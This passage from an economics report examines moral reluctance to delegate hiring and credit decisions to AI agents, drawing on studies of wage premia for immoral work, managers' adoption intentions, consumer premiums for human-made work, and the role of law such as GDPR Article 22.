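where $w$ is the wage, $c$ the effort, $s$ how immoral the job seems, $\theta_i$ how much she cares about that, and $u$ what she could get elsewhere. Employers only have to satisfy the last person they hire. Suppose that ten managers would want an extra $0, $100, $200 and so on up to $900 a month to oversee an agent that rejects applicants. Firms that need three of them must offer $200, although the average manager would want $450. A survey of the average manager's discomfort would greatly overstate the obstacle.

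Their evidence supports the model. Swiss industries that people rated as immoral paid higher wages, even after the researchers controlled for many differences between workers and jobs. In laboratory labour markets, a job could require a dishonest statement that reduced donations to good causes. The less scrupulous participants got more of this work but no more of the neutral work.

In one of these experiments, the number of jobs was fixed, so refusing a job prevented no harm. Workers who accepted could pay to reduce the harm, which should have attracted anyone who cared mainly about results. The more moral participants still stayed away. They seem to have wanted no part in the work, which is close to what this report calls an objection on principle.

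The higher pay also persisted as participants gained experience, so the market did not erode their objections. Instead, it selected people who objected less and compensated the others. There is no evidence yet that overseeing agents has a bad name, but if it acquired one, firms that delegate might have to pay more to recruit managers, and that extra pay would be part of the cost of using an agent. Sorting does not necessarily put callous people in charge, however. Participants hired for immoral work chose to reduce the harm more often than participants hired for moral work chose to increase the benefit, which surprised the researchers.

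### Managers who stand in the way

The owner of a firm may want agents more than the managers who would have to use them do. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, cite a study of Pakistani football factories in which workers misinformed the owners about a cost-saving technology, and few factories adopted it.

In November 2025, Merritt and colleagues ran a survey experiment with about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Each manager watched a two-minute video that summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, summarised evidence that it displaces workers, or gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then rated their intentions to adopt AI in their teams, argue for it, and hire or lay off staff.

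The video about displaced workers lowered managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the average for those who saw the neutral video. The video about productivity had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers were already optimistic. More than 70% felt positive about AI beforehand, and only 13% expected it mainly to displace workers.

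Managers who watched a video about displaced workers planned to use less AI. This looks like moral concern for staff, but the other results make that less certain. The video also made managers plan to employ fewer people, by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is odd if they wanted to protect jobs. Half of its effect on plans for AI came from managers thinking less of AI's benefits, which seems more like doubt about performance. The researchers suggest that alarming news makes managers hold on to the status quo. The experiment also measured only what managers said they would do just after a short video, and a manager whose director wants agents by spring may act differently.

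In the example, the same opinions about delegation can lead to 40% or 100% adoption, depending on who in the firm has the final say. If the manager feels the moral discomfort herself but receives only 5% of any saving as a bonus, even a free agent brings her only 25 cents per decision. That is less than the $3 at which she values her discomfort, so she delegates only the 40% of decisions that she doesn't mind delegating, however cheap the agent gets. An owner who feels no discomfort and can insist on delegation would delegate every decision as soon as the agent cost less than $5.

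McKinsey expects companies to give purchasing agents autonomy more slowly than individual shoppers do, because a shopper can authorise an agent by herself while a company needs the agreement of its budget owners, lawyers and risk teams. Once companies start, McKinsey expects them to do so on a much larger scale. A company policy can also spare managers some discomfort, because they no longer have to decide each time whether to delegate.

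### Customers who might pay for a person

Firms would keep people in some jobs if customers paid enough extra for human work. Conlon and Schwardmann's *Creative destruction* (2026) tested whether customers would pay more, with 1,025 Americans and more than 1,600 simple computer games. People designed some of the games by sending an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. An AI designed other games without human help, giving the coding agent a single set of instructions. Buyers then said how much of their bonus they would pay to play a game for a minute instead of a basic version of it.

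In the first study, buyers offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. The AI also beat professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators in a later study. Telling buyers who had designed each game didn't significantly change the AI's lead, which was 6.8 cents without this information and 6.0 cents with it. Buyers correctly recalled the labels for 93% of games. They also didn't pay more when they learned that the money would go to the person who had designed the game.

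The result is strong evidence that a label alone is worth little, at least for this product. But the "human-designed" games were also coded by AI, so buyers who value handmade things had little handmade work to pay for. Buyers also knew nothing about the designers as people. Conlon and Schwardmann say it is less clear how far their findings extend to markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

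Some market data point the other way. Fortune (2026) describes a report by CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, covering sales between June 2025 and May 2026. One in six models uploaded was AI-generated, but these made up only 2.6% of sales and brought in $1 of every $90 of revenue. This implies that the average AI-generated model sold for a little over 40% of the average price of the others. Buyers may have preferred human work, or the AI-generated models may have been worse, and the figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

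Studies of art and music tend to find that people prefer human-made work. ProMarket (2026) reports research in which listeners enjoyed AI-generated music, and even preferred it, until they learned how it was made. East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) describes a similar preference for human artwork. But Abel and Johnson found, using a short story labelled as AI-written, that what people say about a work can differ from what they pay for it.

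Tom Lane and co-authors designed an experiment to measure more carefully how much people would pay for AI-made work. Their 2025 laboratory study, *No silver lining*, had found consumers indifferent between human and AI production. The plan for the new experiment, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), describes auctions of prints and of mugs with short poems on them, with about 250 British participants in each of four groups. Each participant would get £12 to bid with and would know whether a person or an AI had made the pictures or poems. The winner would pay the second-highest bid, so participants would do best to bid what an item was worth to them. The researchers also planned to match the human and AI items on how much people would pay without knowing their origin, which isn't possible with the CGTrader figures. They predicted lower bids for the AI versions of both the prints and the mugs.

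Even a clear preference for human art would be weak evidence of demand for human decisions. Someone buying a print can choose a human artist, but a job applicant doesn't buy the hiring decision and can't pay for a person to make it. A firm that charged applicants for a human reader would probably cause more outrage than one that used an agent. A bank customer, by contrast, could pay a few dollars more for a human adviser. The customers in Yang and colleagues' experiment followed advice more often when a banker was involved, but they weren't asked what they would pay for one. In the example, a person costs $4.90 more than an agent priced at ten cents, and a firm would have to recover that difference from its customers.

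### The case that reluctance only delays adoption

Agents can spread even if moral reluctance persists. In the example, adoption more than doubles while everyone's principles stay the same. Firms that hold out then lose ground to competitors, and firms that delegate can recruit managers who don't mind doing so. New firms may never have had people making these decisions, so nobody there has to give up that role.

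This argument is most persuasive about quality. The example assumes that agents decide as well as people, but agents are improving quickly. Suppose that 100 of the manager's 300 applicants are qualified, and that she would wrongly reject 30 of them while an agent would wrongly reject ten. If she insists on reading the files herself, 20 more qualified people lose their chance. At some point, refusing to delegate may feel worse than delegating, and her moral cost would turn negative. At these error rates, Wang and colleagues' job seekers were, on average, already about as happy with the AI as with the person.

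People can also stop acting on their reluctance without deciding to. A clerk who approves an agent's decisions may gradually stop reading them, as the paid testers of Claude Code seem to have done. An investor who never changes a default ends up with software managing her money.

However, the argument about quality depends on decision-makers being able to see that quality, and managers get no feedback on the people they reject. The evidence from Claude Code also can't show that people grow comfortable with an agent that denies families loans. Even if reluctance only delays adoption, the delay could be long. Electricity took decades to spread, though few people had moral objections to using it.

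### The case that reluctance sets a lasting limit

Price cuts do less to encourage adoption as an agent's price approaches zero, because less money is left to save. In the example, cutting the price from $3 to $1 saves another $2 per decision, while cutting it from ten cents to nothing saves another ten cents. People who still refuse when agents are nearly free have already turned down almost all the money a cheaper agent could save them.

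For important decisions, that money is also small compared with what is at stake. Having the manager read 300 applications would cost $3,000, which is 5% of the first year's salary for a job that might pay $60,000 a year. A firm can easily afford that if its staff or customers care about having her do it. People may also become more willing to pay for human attention as other things get cheaper.

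The strongest moral objections to AI agents are unlikely to fade as people get used to the technology, and may gain support. Opponents of genetically modified food kept it out of most European shops for decades, and serious incidents with agents could produce similar opposition.

The best argument for a lasting limit on delegation is that law turns some people's reluctance into a rule for everybody. The recruitment agency in the competition example had to delegate because its rivals did. If the law requires a person to make the decision, rivals can't undercut the agency by delegating. Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions in hiring and credit, however accurate they are. Government agencies also have no competitors that could win over their citizens by deciding more cheaply.

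The apparent ceiling on agent adoption would then depend on what forecasters count, since a reviewer may approve whatever the agent recommends. If 70% of government agencies do require human involvement in automated decisions about citizens by 2029, forecasters who count only the decisions that agents make alone will find a low ceiling, while those who count the decisions that agents prepare and officials sign could find hardly any.
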